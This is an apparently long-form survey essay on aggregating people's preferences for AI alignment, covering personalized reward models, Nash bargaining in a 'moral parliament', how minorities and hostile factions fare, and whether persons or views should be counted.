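where φ_1 might reward brevity and φ_2 formality, and the weights add up to 1. The shared functions learn from everyone's data, so a newcomer has to supply only enough comparisons to estimate K weights. These weights resemble a value profile, and a delegate who used the formula would be one who adds up a person's values.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with a single Bradley–Terry model and with PAL. They used TL;DR, simulated people, and PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. The table gives accuracy for people whose data was not used to train the shared functions.

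| Dataset | People in training | Comparisons from each new person | Single model | PAL | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training rater | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training rater | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Simulated, very diverse | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
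| Simulated, most alike | 1,000 | 9 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

On PRISM, PAL correctly predicted 70.8% of new choices by people in its training data but only 59% of newcomers' choices. The approach with personal weights scored 71% for both groups. Its advantage over the single model was smaller when the simulated people were more alike. It also shrank on TL;DR when the training raters supplied 150 comparisons each instead of 100. Extra data from each person makes personal models more accurate, but it also gives the single model more training data.

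Later work tries to learn more from a few comparisons. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) start every newcomer from shared weights chosen so that a few adjustments will fit them to her. In training, they also give more importance to people whose preferences are hard to learn, since an ordinary average would favour the majority. They report better results than earlier methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead tracks how uncertain each person's weights are, on the grounds that weights estimated for one person in isolation are unreliable.

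No method is best on every test. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several, including PAL and LoRe, on people's reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Google. Each method picked from 64 machine-written reviews and was scored on how much the chosen text overlapped with what the person actually wrote. VPL, which turns a person's comparisons into a hidden code, did best among the methods with shared functions. On PRISM, however, Bose and colleagues had found VPL less accurate for newcomers than a single model. A new method in the 2026 paper did as well as VPL using a profile of the user's content instead of her comparisons.

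### How much data a person has to supply

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the trade-off, using the 0-to-100 ratings that 1,394 PRISM participants gave to answers. Some people rarely go below 60, while others use the whole scale. The paper compares three ways of converting a shared reward model's scores into a person's ratings. The first uses the same straight line for everyone, the second fits a separate line to each person, and the third, called shrinkage or partial pooling, takes a weighted average of the personal and shared lines.

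The typical error was 25.5 points with the shared line, 23.7 with personal lines and 23.3 with partial pooling. Participants had supplied between 6 and 144 ratings. Personal lines needed about 20 ratings to do as well as the shared line. Partial pooling did worse than the shared line at around three ratings, but better from five onwards.

The weight on a person's own data in partial pooling is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

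where τ² is how much people really differ from one another (the variance) and V is the sampling error in the person's own estimate. V falls as she supplies more ratings. If the noise in a single rating has 20 times the variance of the differences between people, n ratings give V = 20τ²/n, so ω = n/(n + 20). Five ratings then give her own data a weight of a fifth, and a hundred give it five sixths.

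The same arithmetic extends to group models. Suppose group membership accounts for half of the variance between people, and the groups are large enough for their averages to be precise. The noise is still set at 20, so personal and shared models break even at 20 ratings. The expected squared errors are as follows, with the error of one model for everyone set to 1.

| Ratings per person | One model | Group model | Personal model | Personal, shrunk towards everyone | Personal, shrunk towards the group |
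|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

A personal model now needs 40 ratings to match the group model. If the groups accounted for 80% of the variance, it would need 100. The last column is always best, so prediction doesn't require choosing between persons and groups. *CARD* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing in a user's style, and falls back on cluster models for people who have supplied little text. However, the table overstates how well group models predict, because it assumes that everyone is in the right group, and with five ratings each, many people might be in the wrong one.

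Results on PRISM also provide some direct evidence for grouping. Raj reports that P-GenRM, a method that clusters users around prototypes, predicted ratings in held-out conversations better than his own method did. The two methods differ in other ways, so clustering may not fully explain the difference.

People's ratings can be very noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and in some cases as much as 90. The search targeted inconsistencies, so the count doesn't show how common they are. But a delegate based on a handful of ratings could end up treating a noisy score as the person's real view.

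A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to recruit more people or ask each one more questions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. For m people with n comparisons each, the main part of the limit is proportional to the square root of

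(variation within people / n + variation between people) / m.

Asking each person more questions reduces only the first term, while adding more people reduces both. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person.

That is good advice for testing a model, but one comparison reveals very little about the person who made it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) starts from a 2025 result that one comparison per person isn't enough even to find the population's average utility. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour X over Y. Everybody might choose X 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose X and the rest always Y. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because their choices would match 52% of the time in the first and always in the second. A group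 delegate that averages its members' utilities therefore needs repeated answers from individuals, even though it represents none of them separately.

### From predicting choices to bargaining

Personal reward models look especially good when each person can get a different answer. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. A single model can satisfy only 51%, while personal models can satisfy everyone. A parliament dividing a budget has to reach one decision for everyone, so more accurate models of individuals won't remove the conflict.

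Better prediction may also make no difference to bargaining. The partly pooled lines in Raj's experiment rescale people's scores but preserve the order of preferences for all but one of the 1,394 participants, so they can't correct a model that ranks two answers the wrong way round. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. The best general models predict 75.9% of choices correctly, and rescaling their scores wouldn't change that figure. Such rescaling doesn't affect the result of the Nash formula either. If delegates used these lines as their utilities, all but one would want the same outcome as before.

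Shrinkage can even do harm. Suppose the organiser in the budget example has 20 noisy answers from each person and, following the formula, moves everyone's value profile halfway towards the population average. A supporter of C then appears to care 30% about A, 15% about B and 55% about C. If personal delegates add up these values, the Nash formula gives the whole budget to A. With 100 answers each, the profiles move only a sixth of the way, but A still gets 75%, B 25% and C almost nothing. C's supporters lose all or nearly all of their tenth of the budget, even though every person has a delegate and the organiser has a sensible estimate of what each one wants.

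Shrinkage moves each person's estimate towards the average without changing the average. If the organiser divides each person's weight among the causes in the estimated proportions, A has a total weight of 60, B 30 and C 10, so the budget again splits 60/30/10. As with people with mixed values, this happens because the weights are added together.

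## How small minorities fare

C's ten supporters have already lost their share of the budget to clustering, averaging and shrinkage. A smaller minority is even more likely to lose its share, although a few designs give it far more than a proportional one. Suppose one of A's sixty supporters switches to a new cause, E, so that the hundred people now divide 59/30/10/1. In the world's population, a minority of E's size would be about eighty million people.

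| Design | E's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Own delegate, headcount weighting | 1% |
| Own delegate, square-root weights | 5.8% |
| Own delegate, equal group weighting | 25% |
| Shares a delegate with C, who averages or follows the majority | 0 |
| Shares a delegate with C, who multiplies | 1% |
| No parliament, largest group decides | 0 |

Giving each group equal weight helps a minority only if it is smaller than the average group. If the organiser divided people into 200 groups, a group with 1% of the population would get 0.5% of the budget.

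The Nash formula avoids leaving any delegate with nothing whenever possible, which can look excessive. Suppose option X gives 99 people a value of 1 each and the hundredth person nothing, while option Y gives everyone 0.01. If the parliament must choose one option outright, the formula selects Y, because X scores zero. If the parliament can use a lottery, the formula gives X a chance of about 99%, which is much easier to defend.

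### Too few seats

The formula accepts fractional weights, but a parliament whose delegates debate and vote needs whole delegates. Newberry and Ord would enlarge the parliament to avoid fractions. These shares require a hundred seats, however, and a designer who simulates each delegate with a language model may want fewer to save money.

With 20 seats, the four causes are due 11.8, 6, 2 and 0.2 seats. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives them 12, 6, 2 and 0, so E has no delegate. With 50 seats, E is due half a seat and ties with A for the last one. With 51, E gets a seat and nearly twice its proper share of the votes. If the designer always rounded down, E would get no seat until the parliament had 100.

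Rounding does more harm when a population has many small minorities. Ten groups with 1% each would together be due two of the twenty seats, so at least eight of them would have no delegate of their own. The designer could fill the last seats by lot, which would give each group the right number of seats on average. That might be acceptable if the parliament met often and drew new delegates each time. It would do little for the groups left out of a parliament like PCEV, which votes only once.

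Imagined delegates, however, don't need equal votes. Four delegates with 59, 30, 10 and 1 votes take less computation to simulate than twenty with one vote each, and no group's share has to be rounded to a whole number of delegates. With unequal votes, pooling helps the smallest group if it keeps its own delegate.

### Spending influence on one issue

A small minority can do better than these shares suggest if it cares mainly about one thing, like the opponents of animal cruelty in Arbital's example.

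To see how much a 1% minority can get this way, suppose that 99 people want the whole budget to go to A. The hundredth, Erin, wants it to go to a different cause, but she would value a complete ban on cruel farming just as much as getting the entire budget. If there is no agreement, nobody spends anything and cruel farming continues. The ban would be as bad for each of the others as losing 0.5% of the budget.

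If the parliament decides the two issues separately, Erin gets 1% of the budget and no ban, because a ban alone would leave the others worse off than no agreement. If it decides them together, she gives up her 1% in return for the ban. The others then have the equivalent of 99.5% of the budget instead of 99%, so everybody gains. More generally, Newberry and Ord point out that delegates can concentrate their bargaining power only when several decisions come before the parliament at once. A parliament that takes decisions one by one can't tell when a delegate should concede an early one to win a later one.

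Now suppose that a complete ban costs the others a fraction c of the budget, that Erin's delegate has a fraction w of the total weight, and that the ban can cover any share p of the farms. If she gives up her share of the budget, the Nash score is

(1 − cp)^(1−w) × p^w,

which is largest when p = w/c, or when p = 1 if w is greater than c. With a weight of 1%, Erin can get a complete ban if it costs the others no more than 1% of the budget. If it costs them 5%, the ban covers only a fifth of the farms. As one of two equally weighted groups, she could get a complete ban that cost them half the budget.

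The formula ignores the units of utility, so the result would be the same if Erin cared a thousand times more about the farms. She does well because she is willing to give up everything else. Yudkowsky thinks it is fair that she has to make that sacrifice. He would not give animals their own delegates, partly because some people may not care about animals, and programmers who want to be fair have no particular reason to side with the people who do.

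A parliament that adds up scores must compare how strongly people feel, and this can give one person enormous power. One method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg describes a man, Bob, who finds one option good and all the others equally worthless. With n options, rescaling to a variance of 1 puts his favourite about √n above the rest. For someone who finds half the options good and half bad, the gap is only 2. Bob can therefore outvote nearly √n/2 such people, even if they all consider his favourite bad. With 10,000 options, that is about fifty people. An AI choosing among detailed designs for its successor could have more than 10^21 options, enough for Bob to outvote everyone alive.

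### When most people gain from the harm

Strong preferences don't help a minority if the majority also has a great deal at stake. In Yudkowsky's counter-case on Arbital, 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would happily create artificial people and own them as slaves, while the other 10% are horrified. He assumes that the majority gains so much from its new powers that even a strong minority can't stop it in a parliament.

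Under the formula for Erin's ban, a minority with a tenth of the weight can protect only one in eight of the artificial people if slavery accounts for 80% of what the majority hopes to gain. The artificial people have no delegates because they don't exist yet.

Yudkowsky's suggested remedy is a check from outside the parliament. The AI would work out what everyone's improved wishes imply, then ask whether the project's contributors would approve the result if their own wishes were improved. They could only accept or reject it. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out the parts of people's values that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. The AI would put the second result to the same test and shut down if that was rejected too.

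This could stop the slavery, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Yudkowsky defends the veto by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built. That may justify the contributors in refusing, but it doesn't protect a minority that played no part in the project.

### A faction that wants others to suffer

Erin has more influence when the others can give her what she wants without giving up much themselves. A minority can also gain influence because the others fear what it wants. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve it and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

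PCEV's delegates expect a lottery to decide the outcome, so the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless a lesser one is nearly certain to be chosen. The heretics' delegates prefer the lesser punishment to even a small chance of the maximum one, so most of them agree to vote for it. The lesser punishment can itself be appalling, as long as the AI can devise something far worse.

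In his 2025 post, Cederborg adds that leverage grows with the harm someone wants to do, so a person who wants to inflict minor harm can ask only for minor concessions. He also explains why the problem drew little attention in Bostrom's original version. A person could in principle believe in moral theories whose delegates would want to hurt each other, but few people do. Among billions of people, however, some are certain to want to hurt others.

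Yudkowsky restated the objection with numbers in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, hell is worth −100. Assuming that the other 99% all want the same heaven, the random-dictator baseline gives them an expected utility of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

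The majority would be slightly better off with nothing than with the lottery, so they would give up every resource in the universe to avoid it. If the 1% faction were harmless and only wanted the resources for itself, the majority's baseline would be 0.99, and they would concede no more than 1%.

The figure of −0.01 shows the most the others would concede, but the faction may settle for less. Suppose its members place no value on other people's heaven, and value having all the resources h times as much as they value hell for everyone else. The lottery offers them a 1% chance of hell, so they won't accept less than 0.01/h of the resources. The weighted Nash formula gives them this minimum plus about 1% of the rest. They get only 2% if h is 1, but 50.5% if h is 1/50, and nearly everything as h falls towards 1/100. The faction's power therefore depends on how hard it is to satisfy with resources,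 as well as on how much harm it wants to do.

### How grouping changes the faction's leverage

Yudkowsky and Cederborg consider a parliament with one delegate per person. The same calculation applies if the organiser forms groups, though neither works out that case. If the faction's chance in the lottery is w, the others' baseline is (1 − w) − 100w.

| Who represents the faction | Chance of hell in the lottery | Baseline for everyone else |
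|---|---|---|
| Its own delegates, headcount weighting | 1% | −0.01 |
| A group with 1.9% of the population, where the faction has a majority | 1.9% | −0.92 |
| One of ten delegates with equal weight | 10% | −9.1 |
| A larger group that follows its non-fanatical majority | 0 | 1 |

The faction is much more dangerous as one of ten equal groups. The others would accept losing everything and a punishment 9% as bad as hell. The faction could also use a milder threat. With a weight of 1%, it can make the others surrender everything if hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good, but with a weight of 10%, the threshold falls to nine times.

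With headcount weighting, a single fanatic among eight billion people could get everything they want only if hell were about eight billion times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg thinks it is safe to assume that a clever enough AI could always devise an outcome far worse than the one under discussion. But if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, a faction below a certain size could not get everything it wants.

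Absorbing the faction into a larger group removes its leverage if the group's delegate follows the majority. The faction also loses its leverage if the delegate multiplies members' gains relative to a baseline of nothing, because hell would leave most members far below zero. Multiplying would normally give the same result as a parliament of persons, but here pooling changes what the winner of the lottery would do, and therefore the disagreement point. Averaging members' utilities is less safe, since a fanatic with large enough utilities could outweigh the rest of the group.

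Absorption also silences harmless minorities. If Erin shared a delegate with people who cared only about A, and the delegate followed the majority, she would lose her ban just as the fanatics lost the hell they wanted. An organiser who wants to silence the fanatics but not Erin has to judge their values. A method that uses only the size of groups or the distances between value profiles can't distinguish them from her.

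### Changing the disagreement point

In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg had given "more-than-sufficient reason" to drop the random-dictator baseline. He named no replacement and added that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement coherent extrapolated volition anyway.

Dropping the lottery and letting the delegates vote as they would in a normal parliament would protect the population from a tiny faction that hates it. Cederborg objects that 51% of people who agreed about everything could then do whatever they liked to the other 49%. Even if they thought it would be only mildly pleasant to see the others suffer, a powerful AI would arrange it. Real majorities have to worry about resistance or civil war, but a majority with such an AI on its side would not.

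Another option is to keep the Nash formula but use each delegate's worst available outcome as the disagreement point. An AI that could put most people in hell could presumably put anyone there, so everyone's disagreement point would be −100. The faction's threat is then useless, because hell gives the others no gain over that point. But the share of the budget hardly matters to anyone compared with escaping hell, so the formula almost just adds up utilities. In the budget example, A gets everything, and B, C and E get nothing.

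If the disagreement point is instead that the AI does nothing, harmless minorities keep their shares. A 1% faction that doesn't care what happens to the others gets 1% of the resources, since hell would leave the others worse off than no agreement. The problem returns if the faction resents the others' happiness. If it dislikes their having resources as much as it likes having them itself, it needs more than half of everything before it prefers any agreement to none, and the formula gives it 50.5%.

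The researcher known as Davidad arrived at a similar baseline after an exchange with Cederborg. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he had proposed Nash bargaining among everyone with a stake in a powerful AI, starting from a random dictator. When Cederborg objected, Davidad explained that the dictator could choose only Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence, meaning changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The dictator therefore could not choose to hurt heretics.

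Cederborg replied that there may be no Pareto improvements. Suppose that Gregg and Jeff both consider it intolerable for a powerful AI to leave heretics unpunished, and that each person is a heretic to at least one of them. Then any change that makes someone's life better is unacceptable to Gregg or Jeff. Even when Pareto improvements exist, they can be grim. If one person wants half of humanity punished and another cares only about the average quality of life, a deal between them could make that half miserable and everyone else much happier.

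Cederborg and a reader returned to the argument in the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* in 2025. The reader imagined nine heretics and a fanatic who each have one cake, and a machine that can make twenty more. The fanatic likes cake but dislikes heretics getting it. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, everyone is better off, though the reader admitted that this wasn't especially fair. Cederborg answered that one person among billions is enough to block every deal, because some people would rather have no powerful AI than one that fails in what they see as its moral duty, and no number of cakes would change their minds.

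The reader eventually agreed that this defeated Davidad's baseline, and suggested comparing each proposal with what would happen if the AI already existed but did nothing. Nobody could then reject a proposal merely because the AI existed. Cederborg replied that someone might not regard a completely passive AI as in charge, and so might still prefer it to an active one that neglected its duty. He also gave an example that involves no hostility, in which two believers want to rebuild different ancient Egyptian temples from the same stones, and neither will accept an AI that rebuilds the other temple.

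A rule that requires Pareto improvements gives every delegate a veto, whatever its weight. Pooling people into value groups would reduce the number of vetoes from billions to a handful, which might leave some options that no delegate would veto. But anyone outvoted within their group would lose the protection that the rule was meant to provide.

### A veto over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own proposal restricts which preferences the delegates may pursue. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if that preference showed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else. In Yudkowsky's example, the rule would exclude the faction's wish for hell but not its other aims. If the faction then wanted the resources for itself, the others' baseline would rise from −0.01 to 0.99.

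The rule can conflict with what almost everybody wants. Cederborg imagines a man, Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to stay that way. Everyone else would like the AI to change him, they all feel equally strongly, and the change would have no side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that follows Cederborg's rule would leave him alone. Cederborg accepts that his rule is incompatible with an AI that does what humanity as a whole wants, and concludes that nobody should build such an AI. This makes the rule hard to accept for someone who still wants a parliament to settle disputes between people.

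It is also often unclear whom a preference is about. A farmer might veto Erin's ban on the grounds that it is a preference about how he lives. Allowing that veto would take away the influence that a harmless minority gains by caring about one issue, but disallowing it would require someone to decide which restrictions on a person count as preferences about him. Cederborg acknowledges that there will be many borderline cases, and regards people's influence over preferences about themselves as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

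The organiser could apply the rule to each person's preferences before forming any groups. Steve would then have the same protection whether he had his own delegate, shared one with a million people or belonged to a group that always outvoted him. But the rule covers only the people whose wishes the AI consults, so it would not protect farm animals or the artificial people in Yudkowsky's counter-case.

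## Should persons or views be counted?

C's ten supporters get a tenth of the budget if groups are weighted by size and a third if all groups have equal weight. Someone could defend the tenth on the grounds that every person counts equally. Defending the third requires a different kind of reason, since no supporter of C has a better claim than a supporter of A. One possible reason is that a view deserves a hearing however few people hold it.

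### The case for persons

If the budget goes to A, the people who wanted B lose something, but the view that B matters does not, because a view has no life that can go better or worse. Equal group weighting gives a supporter of A a sixth of the weight of a supporter of C only because A has more supporters, which is a poor reason to give her less.

People are also easier to count than value groups. An organiser can give everyone a delegate before she knows anything about their values, whereas value groups depend on her survey questions and how many groups she wants. It can still be unclear who "everyone" includes. Arbital discusses very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients whom future doctors might revive. But if every person has equal weight, wrongly including or excluding one of them changes only about one eight-billionth of the total weight.

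Yudkowsky adds a political argument for consulting everyone alive, which he regards as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. Suppose Alice wants a future AI to follow her improved wishes instead of Bob's. Carol, Dennis and Evelyn have no reason to back her unless they expect her wishes to be closer to theirs than Bob's are. They might as well ask for an AI that consults all five. This agreement is easiest to reach early, before anyone knows what the AI will conclude. A simple rule also leaves its designers little discretion, and outsiders can check whether they followed it.

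Yudkowsky considers two reasons to count humans but not other mammals: people could be wrong to think that animals matter so much, and the animals' improved wishes could be horrible. He notes that similar reasons would allow the project's contributors to consult only themselves, so he relies on a third, which is that animals are not funding the project, permitting it, or getting angry about being left out. He applies the same reasoning to the dead. The physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if he is left out, and the AI can still include him if most people's improved wishes favour it.

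Infants and uncontacted tribes can't obstruct the project either, yet Yudkowsky includes them. He thinks it is worse to ignore powerless people who are alive than powerless people who are dead, and the living will have to inhabit the future that the AI shapes. Relatives might also object if infants or tribes were left out, and including them keeps the boundary simple. So the argument is partly about avoiding conflict and partly about decency. These aims can lead to different answers, since avoiding conflict alone might favour giving more weight to people who can cause more trouble.

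The commenter who listed alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence, makes that objection. The commenter also denies that any option stands out enough to end the argument. If the aim is to prevent a fight, the commenter would expect a rule that gives each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights would instead reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator.

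The commenter compares the designer to someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to behave well. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could reasonably object to either. Growth might make the dispute unimportant to people who just want happy, normal lives, but not to people who care about what happens in the world at large, because fulfilling any of their preferences uses resources that others want. A respondent directs the commenter to sections added to the article, including one on why everyone should be included, but doubts that these sections will be satisfying.

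The objection shows that equality doesn't follow from wanting to avoid a fight, but it weakens the case for counting persons instead of views less. The rival rules on the commenter's list differ in which individuals get weight and how much, but all of them give weight to individuals and none gives a seat to a view.

### A chamber for views

*Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) proposes a Chamber of Discourses, whose members would represent discourses. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, such as market liberalism or sustainable development. It includes assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and which relationships are natural, so it contains beliefs about how the world works as well as values. One person can partly accept several discourses.

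Their main argument is that policies improve when critics attack them from many directions, so every relevant discourse needs a representative, however many people hold it. Even a view that nobody holds can be useful, as when the Catholic Church appointed a Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Allocating seats in proportion to support could make decisions worse, because groups that lean one way tend to move further that way as they talk. A forum that copied a lopsided population might therefore end up at an extreme.

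Dryzek and Niemeyer present discourse representation as a way to hold a real discussion when the people affected are too numerous to take part, or when nobody can run an election among them, as in much of international politics. They don't claim that discourses matter morally apart from the people who hold them, or that representing discourses is always better than representing individuals.

They rule out electing the members, because elected members would represent constituencies of individuals. Drawing members at random can easily leave a view out of a group, because large deliberative forums usually divide into groups of no more than about twenty. In the population that divides 59/30/10/1, a random group of twenty would have no supporter of C 12% of the time and no supporter of E 82% of the time.

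Their preferred method applies Q methodology to several hundred randomly chosen people to find common patterns, or discourses, in how they rank statements about the issue. A person's loading on a discourse is the correlation between that pattern and her own ranking. The people with the highest loadings are candidates to represent that discourse. Each discourse would have several representatives, so that one poor speaker doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

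An earlier study of Russian politics in the late 1990s, by Dryzek and Holmes, shows who might be chosen to represent each of the three discourses it found. A public relations manager had the highest loading, 0.70, on a discourse of continued commitment to democracy despite its failures. A teacher had the highest, 0.59, on one of regret for the end of the Soviet Union, and a student and a construction worker tied for the highest, 0.60, on one of hope for prosperity under a disciplined autocracy. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a person's ranking that the discourse accounts for. That is 49% for the manager and about 35% for the teacher, so a discourse leaves much of even its best representative's ranking unexplained.

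Choosing the people with the highest loadings also selects for extremism. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest using these people when a forum has to produce new ideas, and people who partly accept several discourses when it has to reach a verdict. They also imagine a Chamber of Extremism and a Chamber of Moderation sitting in parallel.

### What a thousand people who agree can prove

Another argument for counting views is that many people may hold a belief on the same evidence. Suppose a thousand people believe that A is the best cause because they all read the same report, and such reports are right 70% of the time. A listener who started out evenly undecided should now be 70% confident in A, just as if one person had read it. If three people had investigated separately, each with the same reliability, and all favored A, the listener should be about 93% confident.

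Most people share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose they are all estimating the same thing, such as how much good a project would do. If the errors of any two members of a group have correlation ρ, the average estimate of n members is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. The table applies this to the three groups in the budget example, assuming that errors in different groups are unrelated.

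| Correlation within each group | A's 60 are worth | B's 30 are worth | C's 10 are worth | Weight as evidence (A/B/C, in %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60/30/10 |
| 0.01 | 37.7 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 53.8/33.1/13.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 40.2/35.5/24.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.3/33.3/33.3 |

Weighting by headcount makes sense when people judge independently, and weighting groups equally makes sense when the members of each group all rely on a single source. Even a slight correlation between members' judgments matters in a large population. If the correlation is 0.1, a group counts for no more than ten independent people, however large it is.

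But this argument supports grouping people by the evidence they share, while value groups are based on shared conclusions. If sixty people independently conclude that A matters most, their agreement is good evidence for A. An organiser who puts them in one group and gives it the same weight as the ten people who favour C ignores most of that evidence. To apply the argument properly, she would have to ask people how they reached their views.

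### Negotiating among billions

If delegates have to talk to one another, a parliament of views is far more practical, because ten delegates form 45 pairs and eight billion form about 3 × 10^19. This advantage disappears if the parliament only applies the Nash formula to a question as simple as the budget example, since the organiser just has to count how many people support each cause.

An organiser can also reduce the number of delegates without sorting people into groups, by drawing them at random. In a sample of 200, C would typically have between 8% and 12% of the seats, and E would have none 13% of the time. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to count persons but a bad way to make sure that rare views are represented.

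Large numbers cause a second difficulty if each person controls a share of the resources. Suppose a hundred people each have 1% of the budget. Each share is worth 1 to its owner if she spends it on herself, and 0.05 to each person if she spends it on a shared project. If they all contribute, each gets 5 instead of 1, but each would do even better by keeping her own money while the others contribute. For cases like this, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends distributing power as widely as possible if large-scale coordination is feasible, which it says taxation can provide. It also recommends avoiding millions of independent authorities that nobody can compel to contribute. A parliament of persons satisfies both recommendations if its decisions bind everyone.

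### Who speaks for a discourse?

Someone has to decide which discourses exist. Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that their method seems to replace politics with social science and could empower unaccountable researchers. They would limit this by taking the statements from ordinary political language and asking participants whether a plain summary of a discourse describes their views. People with high loadings on a discourse could choose their own representative. Citizens could take over much of the research, with social scientists as advisers, and the researchers could face public hearings.

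These checks would catch a badly described discourse more easily than a missing one. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that an opinion survey will miss any marginal discourse its designer didn't think of, and that different methods may find different discourses. They see no problem in seating representatives found by each method. That is harmless if seats only give people a chance to speak, but if every discourse also has equal weight in the decision, each newly found discourse reduces the weight of all the others.

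Accountability is harder still, because a representative of a discourse does not stand for election. Dryzek and Niemeyer ask instead that she keep speaking in terms that make sense within her discourse, and that she justify any change of mind in those terms. In one citizens' jury on an environmental question, people who had wanted to calm both sides moved towards preservation. Dryzek and Niemeyer think that people outside the jury who shared the original discourse could have followed the reasoning. Environmentalists who stop defending nature for its own sake and start talking only about its economic benefits might fail this test, though the only penalty would be publicity.

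Another danger is that representatives shape the people they claim to speak for. *Systemic Representation*, which examines unelected representatives in the collapsed Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, describes a common concern that such representatives mobilise constituencies in ways open to framing and manipulation. It proposes judging them by different standards depending on their place in the whole democratic system.

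Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that representation can change or even create a discourse, and give a benign example. When American policy-makers began to hear arguments about environmental justice in the late 1980s, poor people from ethnic minorities who lived with pollution gained recognition as people who could act on it. Permanent seats could have a worse effect, because a delegate whose position depends on a category has a reason to keep people in it even after their views have changed. Most citizens' forums reduce this risk by assembling a new chamber for each issue, but a parliament that votes only once, on everything, can't correct its categories afterwards.

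### Competing claims and right answers

Whether to count persons or views depends on what the parliament is for. Suppose A, B and C are treatments for the same disease, and all hundred people want to save as many lives as possible but disagree only about which treatment works. Nobody has a claim to see money spent on a treatment that fails, so a 60/30/10 split would not be fairer to anyone. The organiser should hear the evidence for all three treatments, including the one that only ten people support, and then fund whichever looks best, perhaps setting aside some money for trials.

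Now suppose that A, B and C are parks in three neighbourhoods with sixty, thirty and ten residents, and that everyone wants a park near home. Further argument won't reveal which neighbourhood is right. The residents have competing claims of equal strength, and counting persons gives each claim equal weight. If the organiser asked people only which option they supported, the results would be the same in both cases and wouldn't show which rule to use.

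Many decisions combine claims and judgements. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention a health committee that has to decide whether an expensive lifesaving treatment is warranted. Its members need to know how well the treatment works, but they also have to choose between this patient and others the money could help. Individuals mix claims and judgements too. In another of their examples, a government employee prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for its rival because he fears for his job. His interest in keeping the job is a claim, and should count as much as anyone else's. His moral judgement could be right or wrong, and others can assess his reasons for it.

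One solution is to let a chamber of views examine the options and propose new ones, while delegates for persons make the decision. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest something similar when they say their chamber could advise a legislature. In the budget example, a delegate for a view that nobody holds might suggest a new cause, D, which everyone values 0.8 times as much as their own cause. A hundred personal delegates using the Nash formula would spend everything on D, raising the Nash score from 0.407 to 0.8, even though the delegate who proposed D had no weight in the decision. The argument from criticism therefore supports giving delegates for views a right to speak and make proposals, but gives much less support to giving them weight in the final decision.

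The division of labour fails when the dispute is about who has claims. If Erin merely wants a ban on cruel farming, a 1% weight treats her fairly. But she would say she is reporting what animals are owed, and if she is right, it doesn't matter that only one person in a hundred agrees. A vote among persons can't settle the matter neutrally, because someone must first decide who may vote. Yudkowsky proposes starting with living humans and letting their improved wishes extend the group, but this corrects a wrongful exclusion only if those humans come to care about whoever was left out.

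### When persons can be copied

Counting persons equally becomes much harder if someone can manufacture them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider conscious minds that run on computers and matter morally. With enough hardware, such minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries, and their combined claims would grow with their numbers. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

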